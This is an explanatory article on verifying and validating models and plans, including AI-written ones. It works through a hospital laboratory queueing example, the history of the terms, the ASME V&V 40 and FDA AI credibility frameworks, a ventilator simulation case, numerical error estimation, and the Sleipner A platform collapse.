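# Verification and Validation of AI-Generated Analyses and Plans

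## What verification and validation each show

Verification and validation are the two main checks that analysts run on a model before anyone relies on it. Verification means checking that a calculation, program or proof correctly carries out the model behind it. Validation means finding out how accurately that model represents the real world for a stated use. A plan can therefore pass every check of its arithmetic and still fail in practice. Both terms come from operations research and engineering simulation, but they apply equally to the simulations, schedules and plans that AI systems now write.

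In an invented case, the manager of a hospital laboratory that works day and night asks an AI system how many analysers (the machines that test the samples) the laboratory needs. Samples arrive at an average of 9 an hour and one analyser handles 10 an hour, so the AI's plan provides for one.

But the samples do not arrive evenly. From 07:00 to 10:00, 14 arrive each hour. The analyser takes six minutes per sample, so it can process only 10 an hour. The queue therefore grows by 4 every hour, and by 10:00 twelve samples are waiting, the last of which will wait 72 minutes. An average of 9 an hour over the whole day makes 216 samples. Subtracting the 42 that arrive in the morning rush leaves 174 for the other 21 hours, or about 8.3 an hour. At that rate the queue shrinks by only 1.7 samples an hour and takes seven hours to clear.

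The plan's arithmetic was right, since an analyser that can process 10 samples an hour would keep up indefinitely with 9 evenly spaced ones. But the plan wrongly assumed that samples arrive at a steady rate. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have exposed this error. Somebody had to check when samples reach the laboratory.

### Three objects and the checks between them

Simulation scientists separate the two questions by distinguishing three objects. The real system is the laboratory, with its samples, staff and machine. The conceptual model is the assumptions, mechanisms and simplifications that someone chooses to represent the real system before writing any code. Here, those are steady arrivals, one machine, a fixed six minutes per sample and no breakdowns. The computational model is the program, spreadsheet or solver input that implements those choices.

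*Terminology for model credibility* (1979), by the Society for Computer Simulation's Technical Committee on Model Credibility, gives a standard version of this scheme. Its diagram links "reality", the conceptual model and the "computerized model", with a check for each link. Model qualification determines whether the conceptual model is adequate for its intended conditions of use. Model verification is substantiation that the program represents the conceptual model "within specified limits of accuracy". Model validation is substantiation that the program has "a satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application" under the conditions for which it has been tested and judged suitable.

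Later authors kept the scheme but changed some labels. Sargent's *Verification and validation of simulation models* (2013) and NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) use "validation" for both links that involve the real system.

| Link | Question in the laboratory | SCS Technical Committee | Sargent | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system and conceptual model | Do samples arrive evenly? | Model qualification | Conceptual model validation | Conceptual validation |
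| Conceptual and computational model | Does the program correctly compute the queue that even arrivals would produce? | Model verification | Computerized model verification | Verification |
| Computational model and real system | Do the predicted waits match the measured ones? | Model validation | Operational validation | Empirical validation |

NASA defines verification as determining how far a model complies with the requirements and specifications in its conceptual model, mathematical model or a similar document. Validation determines "the degree to which" a model accurately represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Because validation measures a degree, its outcome is an estimate of error rather than a yes or no, as Oberkampf and Trucano (2002) point out about a nearly identical definition in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*. How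 small the error must be depends on the decision being made.

Whether a model is valid also depends on what it is used for. A model that spreads 9 samples an hour evenly over the day is good enough for ordering a month's supply of chemicals, since about 6,500 samples will need testing in 30 days whatever hour they arrive. The same model is useless for deciding how many analysers to buy. These two decisions give the model different contexts of use. A context of use is the specific decision that an output will inform and the output's role in that decision. Sargent therefore asks modellers to determine validity separately for each question a model is supposed to answer. The statement "This model has been validated" means little unless it specifies the use.

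In validation, the referent is the data or knowledge the analyst compares the output with. NASA allows it to be the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulation, so a comparison with a referent is not always a comparison with reality. Field data are measurements from the real system in operation, such as a week of logged waiting times. The domain of validation is the range of inputs over which the output has agreed with its referent. If the output has been shown to agree only on quiet Sundays, Monday mornings are outside that domain. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits known data. An analyst could calibrate the laboratory model by slowing the simulated analyser until the average wait matched the log, but that match would not be evidence for the model because the analyst had adjusted the model to produce it. Credibility is the trust in an output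 that all this evidence justifies for one context of use.

### How the distinction developed

The terms "verification" and "validation" took decades to acquire settled meanings. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) traces validation back to the operations research of the 1940s, when testing a model and its solution was already a standard phase of a project. Verification was not an issue then because there were no computer-based models to verify. Programs arrived in the 1950s, and for years afterwards authors swapped the two words or used one of them for both ideas. For example, "Verification of Computer Simulation Models", a much-cited 1967 article by Thomas Naylor and J. M. Finger, discussed methods of validation. A year later, George Fishman and Philip Kiviat gave perhaps the first clear definitions: verification determines whether a model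 behaves as the experimenter assumes it does, and validation tests whether it "reasonably approximates a real system".

Politics helped bring about agreement on the two terms. In 1974 the US Congress was uneasy about the simulations behind a national plan for energy independence, and it asked the General Accounting Office to find out whether the government's computer models were correct. The resulting guidelines, which defined both terms, appeared in 1979, the same year as the SCS terminology. Sargent and Balci judge that by the mid-1980s simulation specialists agreed on the meanings, though not on the wording.

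In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm put the distinction between verification and validation as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" Engineers who simulate fluid flow adapted these questions. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations", and credits Boehm and Frederick Blottner of Sandia National Laboratories.

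Roache has a good example of the difference. Some flow programs assume that air is incompressible, which simplifies the equations and does little harm at low speeds. Suppose an engineer runs such a program on a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound. The results will disagree badly with experiment. Yet the program may solve its equations to any accuracy the engineer likes, and nobody could fairly call it a faulty program. The fault is in the choice of equations for that flight. For this reason Roache holds that nobody can validate a code as such, only a particular calculation or a range of calculations made with it. (He has no patience with the philosophical argument that nobody can validate a model of a natural system at all.)

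Software engineering came to define validation differently. The definitions of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), as quoted by Oberkampf and Trucano, make validation a test of whether a program complies with "specific requirements", which are set out in another document. This rule is reasonable for payroll software but inadequate for a model, because the requirements themselves may contain a false assumption. If the requirements for the laboratory program had specified 9 evenly spaced samples an hour, the program would have passed validation in the IEEE sense despite its fatal assumption. Oberkampf and Trucano expected the confusion over definitions to last, because computer scientists and simulation engineers often work on the same projects and use different ones.

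### What changes when an AI writes the model

The three-object scheme assumes that a competent person has studied the system, chosen the simplifications and written them down. The SCS Technical Committee listed a description of the conceptual model, in words or equations, among the minimum documents users should receive. An AI system often produces a running program from a few sentences. Along the way it has to decide what counts as an arrival, whether machines break down and what "enough" means. Unless someone asks for a written account of those decisions, the conceptual model may exist only in the code.

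Verification and validation therefore mean little without first checking fidelity to the request. Fidelity is the match between the problem a person asked to have solved and the problem the generated model encodes. Suppose the manager had asked about urgent samples only, and the AI had modelled all samples in a single queue. The program might compute that queue flawlessly, and its predictions might even agree with the log of average waits, but it would not answer the manager's question.

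Consultants misread their clients long before language models existed, and Boehm's question about the "right product" addressed that problem. But a consultant usually produces documents along the way, such as interview notes or a draft specification, in which the client can correct a misunderstanding. Many AI systems skip those stages, and their builders have often accepted a weak substitute. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) describes four earlier systems for generating simulation code, in all of which a successful run counted as proof of correctness.

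A successful run is weak evidence that a program did what was asked. *OceanCoder* (2026), a study of AI-written simulations for ocean engineering, reports a manual audit of 100 generated programs. Seventy ran to completion, but 22 of those failed the specified task, 16 because the simulation model was configured wrongly and 6 because the program extracted the results incorrectly. All the programs came from a single fine-tuned AI model, so this failure rate should not be assumed for other systems, though they probably fail in similar ways.

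Some newer designs restore a separate check that the model matches what the user intended. *MarkovSim* (2026), an AI agent that builds simulations step by step, first checks that the solver works and then, separately, whether the model represents the intended physics. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) adds a specification between the user's diagram and the code, so that a person can find a misread diagram before any code is written. The same paper notes that a well-formed specification can still fail to represent the intended real system.

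A model can be faithful to a request and still misrepresent the real system, because fidelity compares the model with what somebody wanted. The laboratory plan may well have been faithful. If the manager supplied the average of 9 an hour and asked whether one analyser could keep up, the AI answered the question it received, and the request already contained the wrong assumption. An AI that ignored the average and asked for hourly counts would have departed from the letter of the request and produced a better plan.

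### The same words in other fields

Anyone who reads about AI-generated plans will meet "verification" and "validation" in senses that conflict with the ones above.

In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers hold back from training and use to compare versions of a model. Good performance on it shows that the model predicts well on data like its training data. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* against confusing the related practice of cross-validation, which estimates accuracy on data representative of the training conditions, with validation, which determines whether a model is acceptable for its purpose. A program trained on last year's sample counts could predict the held-back days of that year almost perfectly but become very inaccurate once the hospital opens a new clinic.

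In automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, a program called a plan validator steps through a plan and checks that each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and that the goal is satisfied after the last action. It checks the plan only against a formal description of the world, which it takes as given. In simulation science, this is verification. A plan can pass it and still contain a latent failure, a flaw that stops no step but defeats the goal later. For example, the staff can buy, install, connect and load the single analyser without any problems, but the trouble starts at seven the next morning.

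Meteorologists use "forecast verification" to mean comparing forecasts with the weather that followed, which a simulation engineer would call validation.

Even papers on AI-written models disagree about what the two terms mean. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) uses "validation" for checking that the model specification agrees with the user's description of the problem, and "verification" for testing that the Python program works as intended. The paper states these definitions and uses them consistently. But a reader who saw only "validated" in a summary could easily assume that someone had compared the model with field data. The safest habit is to ignore the label and check what was compared with what.

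### Right and wrong in four combinations

A model can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse, and the laboratory example can illustrate every combination. Here, the "right model" is one that is accurate enough for choosing the number of analysers.

| | Calculation right | Calculation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Arrivals vary by the hour. The program shows 12 samples waiting at 10:00. | Arrivals vary by the hour, but the program empties the queue at the end of each hour. It never shows more than 4 waiting. |
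| **Model wrong** | Arrivals are steady at 9 an hour. The program shows that one analyser keeps up. | Arrivals are steady at 9 an hour, and the program reads "6 minutes per sample" as "6 samples per hour". It recommends two analysers. |

Validating the assumptions alone would miss the case in the top right cell. An expert who reviewed the conceptual model would be right to approve it, but the program would then report a longest wait of 24 minutes instead of 72, and the hospital might well find that acceptable.

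The case in the bottom right cell is more troublesome, because the recommendation is sound. Two analysers handle 20 samples an hour, which is enough for a rush of 14. If the hospital bought them and then checked for queues, it would find none and might conclude that the model was good. Oberkampf and Trucano warn that errors can cancel "and give the appearance of a validated solution". A programmer who later fixed the slip about minutes would turn a good recommendation into a bad one. Roache wants the code fully verified before anyone compares it with experimental data. This example gives a strong reason to agree with him, because agreement between a model and the world is hard to interpret while the program may still contain mistakes.

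A model can misdescribe the world and still be valid for a particular purpose. Hemez (2008), in *Verification and Validation*, a tutorial from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of the Greeks' Earth-centred astronomy. It was wrong about the structure of the heavens but predicted the seasons well enough for growing crops, so by the usual definition it was valid for farmers, though only for questions about seasons. Hemez calls the example provocative and cautions that adjusting a model's parameters enough can make it match the data without revealing how the world works.

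A disagreement between predictions and measurements does not show where the fault is. *Simthesizer* (2026) describes an AI system that writes simulators of the computer systems on which language models run. One of these simulators ran without trouble, but comparison with a trace recorded on the real system showed that it overestimated throughput by 13.4%. Inspection showed that the program had applied a setting to only the final layer of the language model and so undercounted the work. After the correction, it underestimated total throughput by 4.7%. The validation test exposed the mistake, but whether it was a coding error or a wrong assumption depends on what the conceptual model specified, which is one more reason to put that model in writing.

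Comparing a simulation with the real system sometimes reveals a fault in the system rather than in either model. In the early 1970s Harold Anderson, a doctoral student of Sargent's, simulated job scheduling on an experimental IBM computer and compared the output with data from the machine. Sargent and Balci recall that the comparison exposed a programming error in the scheduling rule of the computer's operating system.

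## Stating the decision, the stakes and the accuracy needed

Before anyone checks the laboratory model, the manager has to settle what the check must show. This starts with stating the decision the model will support, because the model's validity depends on its use.

How a model will be used also determines how much evidence it needs. The review *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* describes several uses for simulations of blood flow through mechanical heart valves. To judge whether a valve will cause clots or damage blood cells, engineers combine the simulation with experiments, which may catch its mistakes. To judge whether the valve opens wide enough, they may use the simulation instead of experiments. The simulation needs stronger evidence for this second use because no experiment would catch a mistake before it affected the decision.

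The decision also determines how accurate the analysis must be. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* gives an example in which engineers simulate flow through a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) test nozzle to find out whether the shear stress is low enough to spare red blood cells. The paper proposes comparing the gap between simulation and experiment with the gap between the simulated stress and the level that destroys cells. If the simulated stress is far below the harmful level, a fairly large error won't change the conclusion, but even a small error could reverse it when the stress is close to that level.

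A team should write down its accuracy requirement before seeing how the model performs. If a manager has written "within 10 minutes" and the prediction turns out to be 14 minutes off, the manager has to improve the model or reject it for this purpose. Without a written requirement, the manager may sincerely conclude that 15 minutes was always close enough. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, also points out that setting requirements first limits how much simulation, physical testing and documentation a project needs.

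### The V&V 40 procedure

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much evidence a computer model of a medical device needs. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains the procedure step by step.

The team first states the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern the model will help resolve (for example, "Does this valve open wide enough?"). It then defines the context of use, including any bench tests, animal studies or clinical trials that will contribute to the answer.

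The next step is to assess model risk, which has two parts. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity of the harm if the decision is wrong. Adding an experiment lowers the influence but does not change the consequence, because a bad valve does the same harm to the patient regardless of how the engineers decided to approve it.

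The team then sets credibility goals to match the risk. The standard breaks credibility into 13 factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists under three headings:

- **Verification:** code verification, software quality assurance, discretization error (from dividing space and time into finite steps), solver error and user error.
- **Validation:** the model's form and inputs, the test samples and test conditions, how closely the inputs of model and test match, and the comparison of outputs.
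- **Applicability:** how relevant the measured quantities and the validation tests are to the context of use.

The team chooses a level of rigour for each factor. A low-risk model might need to be compared with a single test sample, and a high-risk one with enough samples for proper statistics. The standard helps the team decide how demanding these checks should be, but does not explain how to carry them out.

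For a team that cannot meet its goals, slides on the standard by the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB) suggest redefining the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the thresholds. This is legitimate if the use really changes, for example because the team adds a bench test. Rewording the description while making the same decision on the same evidence would defeat the purpose.

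### The FDA's version for AI

The FDA adapted this procedure for AI in drug development. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance published that January, covers AI models whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and internal tasks such as drafting a submission. The guidance has seven steps:

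1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Develop a plan to establish the credibility of the model's output in that context.
5. Execute the plan.
6. Document the results and discuss any deviations from the plan.
7. Determine whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The FDA credits V&V 40 with the ideas behind the first three steps. The FDA wrote its own fourth step, which makes sense because ASME developed V&V 40 for physics-based models. For a model that learned from patient records, the choice of records matters far more than discretization error. The plan in the fourth step therefore describes the model, its training data and its evaluation, with more detail and stricter performance criteria when the risk is high.

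Two invented cases illustrate the risk rating. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours under observation in hospital. The developer now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home after their dose. The model's output is the only basis for that choice, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classed as low-risk could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. Together, these two ratings make the model risk high.

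Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system inspects images of every vial to check the fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the influence as low and the model risk as medium.

The guidance is still a draft, and the FDA's page for it is labeled "Not for implementation". *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* (Henderson) notes that the agency had not finalized it more than a year after comments closed in April 2025. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left the pace of the agency's AI work uncertain, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. The FDA now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI under a 2026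 executive order, so a search for the final version may need to include that term.

In January 2026 the agency and the European Medicines Agency jointly issued ten principles. The FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) repeats the call for a clear context of use and for validation in proportion to risk. Its most useful addition is that developers should assess the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. A model that sorts patients well on its own may do worse when tired staff override it or stop questioning it. The principles also call for scheduled monitoring and plain-language information about a model's use and limits. They contain no risk tiers or numerical thresholds, so they do not replace the draft.

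### A worked case: simulated patients on ventilators

Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, applied V&V 40 and FDA guidance to a simulated patient connected to a simulated ventilator. The simulation's intended use is to test software that weans patients off a ventilator by gradually reducing its support. Their example protocol is based on public descriptions of SmartCare/PS, a commercial system that hospitals have used for more than two decades.

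The paper addresses only whether the model represents patients well enough to make a future simulated trial of the software worth running. That trial would test whether the software keeps breath volume, breathing rate and exhaled carbon dioxide within acceptable ranges, and whether volume and pressure stay within guidelines for protecting the lungs. It would also measure how often patient and ventilator fall out of step and check whether the pressure oscillates.

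The context of use is preclinical testing of automated ventilator functions for adults, as an alternative to animal experiments. Bench tests, studies in living subjects and clinical data will also inform the decision, and the model is not to be used to treat patients. The researchers rated the model's influence on the decision as medium and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, which made the model risk medium-low. They then planned nine tests.

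| What the test examines | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|
| Gas exchange (two tests) | Published data |
| Control of breathing, including its response to ventilator support (two tests) | Published data |
| Patient and ventilator falling out of step | Published data |
| Lung mechanics in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Clinical data from ventilated patients |
| Lung mechanics and gas exchange in individuals | Recordings from four ventilated patients |
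| Plausibility of the equations and responses | Literature and expert opinion |
| Known behaviour that nobody programmed in | Literature and expert opinion |

Under the plan's acceptance criteria, a prediction passes if it lies within a 90% confidence interval or if its mean absolute percentage error is at most 10%. Where neither criterion applies, "a well-reasoned justification" is sufficient.

This is a much clearer statement than most models get, but it has weaknesses, and the most doubtful part is the consequence rating. The researchers call the consequence low partly because later validation steps would protect patients, yet they had already counted the other evidence when they rated the model's influence. In V&V 40, the consequence is supposed to be independent of the model's role. When rating influence, the paper describes the decision as whether the weaning software is safe for patients.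 A wrong answer to that question could leave someone with too little breathing support. A low rating is easier to defend if the decision is only whether to proceed to the next preclinical test.

The researchers have also not finished verifying the code. They have run only basic checks, and they say their validation results depend on the program being correct. They want verification completed before anyone uses the model in a regulatory submission. But their context of use already includes regulatory documentation, so by their own standard the model is not ready for that part of it.

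### The laboratory's requirement

The hospital laboratory manager has to decide whether to buy a second analyser. The decision depends on the mean morning wait, which is the average time that samples arriving between 07:00 and 10:00 spend in the queue. Suppose the doctors can accept up to 20 minutes. The manager requires the predicted mean to be within 10 minutes of the true mean.

With that 10-minute allowance, a prediction below 10 minutes means one analyser is enough, because the true wait must be under 20. A prediction above 30 means the hospital should buy a second analyser. A prediction in between doesn't settle the decision, and the manager should decide in advance how to respond, for example by borrowing a second machine for a trial. An allowance of 5 minutes would shrink the undecided range to between 15 and 25, but the laboratory would probably need more measurements to show that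 the model met it.

The AI's original model assumes steady arrivals and predicts no queue. In the rush described earlier, waits climb steadily from nothing to 72 minutes, so the mean is about 36 and the model fails by a wide margin. A model with hourly arrival rates would predict the 36-minute mean, and even if that were 10 minutes too high, the true mean would still exceed the doctors' limit.

Now suppose the manager only wants to know which remedies deserve further study. The hourly model predicts a mean morning wait of zero with a second analyser, 15 minutes with a single faster machine that handles 12 samples an hour, and 18 minutes if couriers move two samples an hour out of the rush. Staff will investigate the best two before anyone spends money.

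| | Buying a second analyser | Choosing remedies to study |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's role** | Predicts the mean morning wait | Ranks three remedies |
| **Influence** | High: the hospital has no other evidence | High: nothing else determines the shortlist |
| **Consequence** | High: late results could delay urgent treatment | Low: staff may waste time or overlook a decent remedy |
| **Accuracy needed** | Within 10 minutes of the true mean | The remedy with the shortest wait is among the top two |

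A model that understated all three waits by 15 minutes would be unfit for deciding on the purchase but would still rank the remedies correctly. Errors that affect only one remedy are more dangerous because they can change the ranking. If the faster machine often breaks down and the model ignores breakdowns, that machine will rank too high. The 3-minute difference between the faster machine and the courier change means very little, so a sensible manager with time would study both.

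### How the statement goes wrong

The most common danger is probably that people will use a model for more than it was approved for. For example, the laboratory model might rank the remedies in March, and in June somebody might quote its 15-minute figure in a request to buy the faster machine. The figure was good enough for a shortlist, but it falls in the undecided range for a purchase, and nobody has shown that it is within 10 minutes of the true value.

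A model's role can grow even if the model doesn't change. If the maker of Drug B stopped measuring sample vials to save money, the AI inspection would become the only check on volume. Its influence would rise from low to high, and the model risk would rise with it. The written context of use therefore has to list the other evidence, and someone has to reopen the assessment when that evidence is no longer available.

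A requirement can also be adjusted to fit the result. The ventilator paper set its criteria in advance, but they still leave some room for this. A prediction that misses by 30% can pass if the published data vary enough to give a wide confidence interval, and a written justification can also excuse a miss. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers exploited this flexibility. A stricter plan would assign one criterion to each test. The FDA's sixth step offers some protection because it requires developers to disclose any change to a criterion.

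Delegating the work to an AI adds the risk of giving it a goal without the decision behind it. Suppose the manager tells the AI to keep the average wait under 20 minutes and does not mention mornings. One analyser would meet that target, even though the morning samples would wait 36 minutes on average. The average over all 216 samples in a day is only about 17 minutes, because the queue clears at about 17:00 and samples that arrive between then and the next morning's rush do not wait.

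A capable AI system may well prompt the manager to specify which hours matter, but the doctors' limit has to come from the hospital. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* that AI agents running engineering simulations still depend on objectives that people define. The manager would do better to give the AI the whole statement: the purchase under consideration, the morning hours, the 20-minute limit and the 10-minute allowance.

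### Are the risk ratings just opinion?

A sceptic could say that all this only makes guesswork look scientific. Nobody can measure whether a consequence is "medium", and the FDA's draft acknowledges that rating model risk takes expertise and judgment. V&V 40 leaves more to its users than some other standards do. According to NAFEMS's *Credibility is everything*, the V&V 40 committee wanted each organization to take responsibility for determining risk, whereas NASA's standard prescribes a level of checking for each risk level.

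The sceptic is right about the ratings, since the ventilator model could move up a tier or more if a stricter reader rated the consequence. The organization that rates the risk also often has a conflict of interest, because it pays for the evidence and a low rating saves it money. The FDA deals with this by urging developers to discuss the rating with the agency before they carry out the plan. A hospital manager with an AI-written plan has no regulator to consult, but could ask a doctor who depends on the results to rate the risk.

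Even so, it is better to write the rating down. The objection above to the ventilator paper's consequence rating was possible only because the researchers had published their reasons. Without a written rating, someone would still have decided how much checking was enough, but outsiders would have had no stated reasons to dispute.

In *Trustworthiness in simulation*, the simulation software company ESRD makes a different and better criticism. It argues that a model can comply fully with the ASME and NASA standards without anyone establishing how large its errors are for the decision at hand. A team could indeed complete every step without writing down a number. That is the best reason to state the required accuracy in minutes, litres or dollars, and to use the risk rating as a guide to how thoroughly to check the model. In the laboratory, the steady-arrivals model is about 36 minutes out against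 an allowance of 10, so it fails whether the risk is rated medium or high.

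## Checking the calculation

Once the accuracy requirement is settled, the laboratory manager can turn to verification. The engineer William Oberkampf defines its two parts in NAFEMS's *Verification & Validation* (2021). Code verification tests the software, mainly by running it on problems with known answers. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run whose exact answer is unknown. Even a program with no bugs can give a poor result if it is run with steps that are too large.

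### Testing the code

Some known answers need only arithmetic. If 10 samples arrive at even intervals each hour and the analyser can handle 10 an hour, no queue should form. Queueing theory supplies harder tests. If samples arrive at random at an average of 9 an hour and each takes exactly six minutes, the long-run mean wait is exactly 27 minutes, so a program that simulates random arrivals should come very close to that. The test problem can leave out the real laboratory's morning rush because it only has to exercise the code.

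Hemez calls comparisons with exact solutions the main "workhorse" of code verification. But exact solutions usually exist only for simple problems, which may leave many of a program's features untested. The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by having the tester choose an answer and then work out which problem has that answer.

Suppose a program calculates the temperature of an object that a heater warms while the room cools it. The program solves

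dT/dt = −T + s

where T is the number of degrees above room temperature, t is the time in hours and s is the effect of the heater. The tester decides that the answer will be T = t². The rate of change of t² is 2t, so the equation holds only if s = 2t + t². The tester enters that heater setting and a starting value of T = 0. After one hour, the program should give T = 1.

A program that uses the simplest stepping method gives 0.829 with steps of a quarter of an hour and 0.918 with steps half as long. Halving the step roughly halves the error, from 0.171 to 0.082, as theory predicts for this method. If the programmer had typed +T instead of −T, the results would approach 1.87 instead of 1 as the steps shrank, and the tester would know that the code had a bug. The test works even if no real heater behaves like this.

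The order of accuracy is the rate at which the error shrinks as the step gets smaller. Halving the step halves the error of a first-order method and quarters that of a second-order method. Salari and Knupp show in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that this test can detect any coding mistake that affects the order. It will miss a mistake that only makes the program slower, because the order doesn't change, and a bug in a feature that the test never uses.

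Companies that sell simulation software do much of this testing, but Oberkampf says their comparisons with exact solutions have often been less thorough than they should be. A solver newly written by an AI has no testing history, so it is usually safer to have the AI use an established solver where one can do the job.

Models that learn from data are harder to verify. Jakeman and colleagues point out that theory gives no expected order of accuracy for many neural networks, and that their errors often stop shrinking as the network and its training data grow. They suggest generating artificial data from a model with known parameters, then checking whether training on those data recovers the known parameters or predictions. They also recommend repeating the training from different random starting points to see how much the error changes.

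### Estimating the error of one run

Many simulations divide space into a grid of cells and calculate one set of values for each cell. Smaller cells usually give a more accurate answer but take longer to compute. In a grid refinement study, the analyst runs the same problem on successively finer grids and uses the changes in the answer to estimate the remaining error.

Suppose an engineer simulates the force of a current on an underwater pipe. Three grids, each with cells half as wide as the last, give 84, 96 and 99 newtons. The answer rises by 12 and then by 3, so each refinement makes the change four times smaller. The formula in MDO Lab's *Grid Refinement Study* turns this ratio into an observed order of accuracy:

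p = ln(12/3) / ln 2 = 2

If the solver uses a second-order method, this is the expected result. The engineer can then estimate what an infinitely fine grid would give, a step called Richardson extrapolation:

99 + 3/(2² − 1) = 100

The three runs were therefore off by about 16, 4 and 1. To report the remaining error, engineers often use the grid convergence index, which Roache proposed in *Perspective*, a paper on uniform reporting of grid studies. The index multiplies the estimated relative error by a safety factor, here 1.25:

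1.25 × (3/99) / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3%

The engineer can report 99 newtons with a numerical uncertainty of about 1.3%. The next two grid refinements would give about 99.75 and 99.94, and no grid, however fine, would give more than 100. If a sensor on the real pipe measures 130, a gap of 30 newtons will therefore remain, and its cause must lie in the equations, the inputs or the measurement. For example, the model may assume a smooth pipe when the real one is covered in barnacles.

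A gap between a simulation's prediction and a test result usually has several causes. Hemez describes a simulation of a composite plate that predicted a vibration frequency of 281.2 hertz, against 274.1 in tests. Hemez attributes about 2.1 hertz of the 7.1 hertz difference to incomplete convergence, 0.7 to a simplification that made the model smaller and 4.3 to modelling error. A finer grid would have reduced only the convergence error, so it could have removed less than a third of the gap.

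Richardson extrapolation is accurate only when the grids are already fine enough, as Phillips and Roy (2014) note. If the pipe runs had given 84, 96 and 105, the observed order would be only about 0.4 and the extrapolated value would be 132, close to the measured 130. A second-order method should give an order near 2, so either the grids are too coarse or the code has a bug. Until the engineer finds out which, the match is not evidence that the calculation is right.

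The same procedure works for steps in time. Suppose the laboratory program, with the correct morning arrivals, counts the queue at the start of each step and holds it constant until the next. With hourly steps, it predicts a mean morning wait of 24 minutes. Half-hour steps give 30 minutes and quarter-hour steps give 33. The change halves from 6 minutes to 3, so the method is first-order and the extrapolated wait is 36 minutes. The hourly prediction is therefore 12 minutes off, which exceeds the manager's whole allowance of 10. It also falls in the range where the manager can't decide. The arrival data and the code are correct, and the error comes from using steps that are too long.

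Simulations that use random numbers also have an error from the limited number of runs. Halving it takes four times as many.

### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of a gas platform, Sleipner A, into a fjord near Stavanger so that the deck could go on top. Workers heard a loud bang and then water rushing into one of the shafts. The base sank within 18 minutes, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). All 22 people on board got off, but the accident cost about $700 million.

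The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. The small triangular spaces between them, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater. The tricell walls had to keep this water out of the cells and shafts, and one wall cracked.

The designers had calculated the forces by finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks called elements and computes the forces in each. They used 23,000 elements for the base. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) explains that the available computers could not handle a finer mesh of the complete structure. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, adds that a late design change had cut the number of elements in the tricell wall from six to four, and that some of them were skewed.

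The investigation by Statoil, the platform's operator, found that the calculated shear forces, which push one part of a wall sideways past the next, were only 53% of the correct values where the wall failed, a shortfall of 47%. Other accounts put the shortfall at 43% to 47%. Partly because the calculated forces were so low, the wall had no stirrups (steel ties that resist shear) where it failed. Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder's investigation reached the same main conclusion and that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the causes.

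A short hand calculation would have exposed the error in the forces. When water presses evenly on a wall between two matching supports, each support carries half the load. In NAFEMS's simplified geometry, the wall is 5 metres long. At a depth of 65 metres, about where it failed, the pressure is roughly 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so each end carries about 1,600 kilonewtons for every metre of height. An analysis that found 53% of that would have given about 870, and anyone comparing the two figures would have questioned the difference. The hand calculation would also have been less work than refining the mesh. In NAFEMS's tests, one common way of extracting bending forces from the stresses needed 32 elements along an edge to come within 5%.

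The faulty analysis and the designers' formula for the strength of the concrete both contributed to the failure. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) reports that the formula predicted failure at a depth of 120 metres, almost twice the actual depth. This was a validation failure, because the formula misrepresented real concrete. The design required the wall to survive to 105 metres, so by that formula it might have passed even with the correct forces. Statoil's team also concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

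Even so, the force error was especially damaging because the engineers relied on the software's unverified results to identify critical places to check by hand. The software underestimated the forces and overestimated the strength, so it never flagged the ends of the tricell walls.

Wackers disputes that anyone made an "error". The team's handbook accepted elements skewed by up to 45 degrees, and those in the tricells were skewed by only 13 and 26 degrees. When outside reviewers raised concerns about irregular elements, the team checked them, corrected some and judged the ones in the tricells harmless. This fairly defends the engineers against a charge of carelessness. But a rule about the shape of elements can't replace an estimate of the error in the forces, and the forces calculated with the approved mesh were still wrong by almost half.

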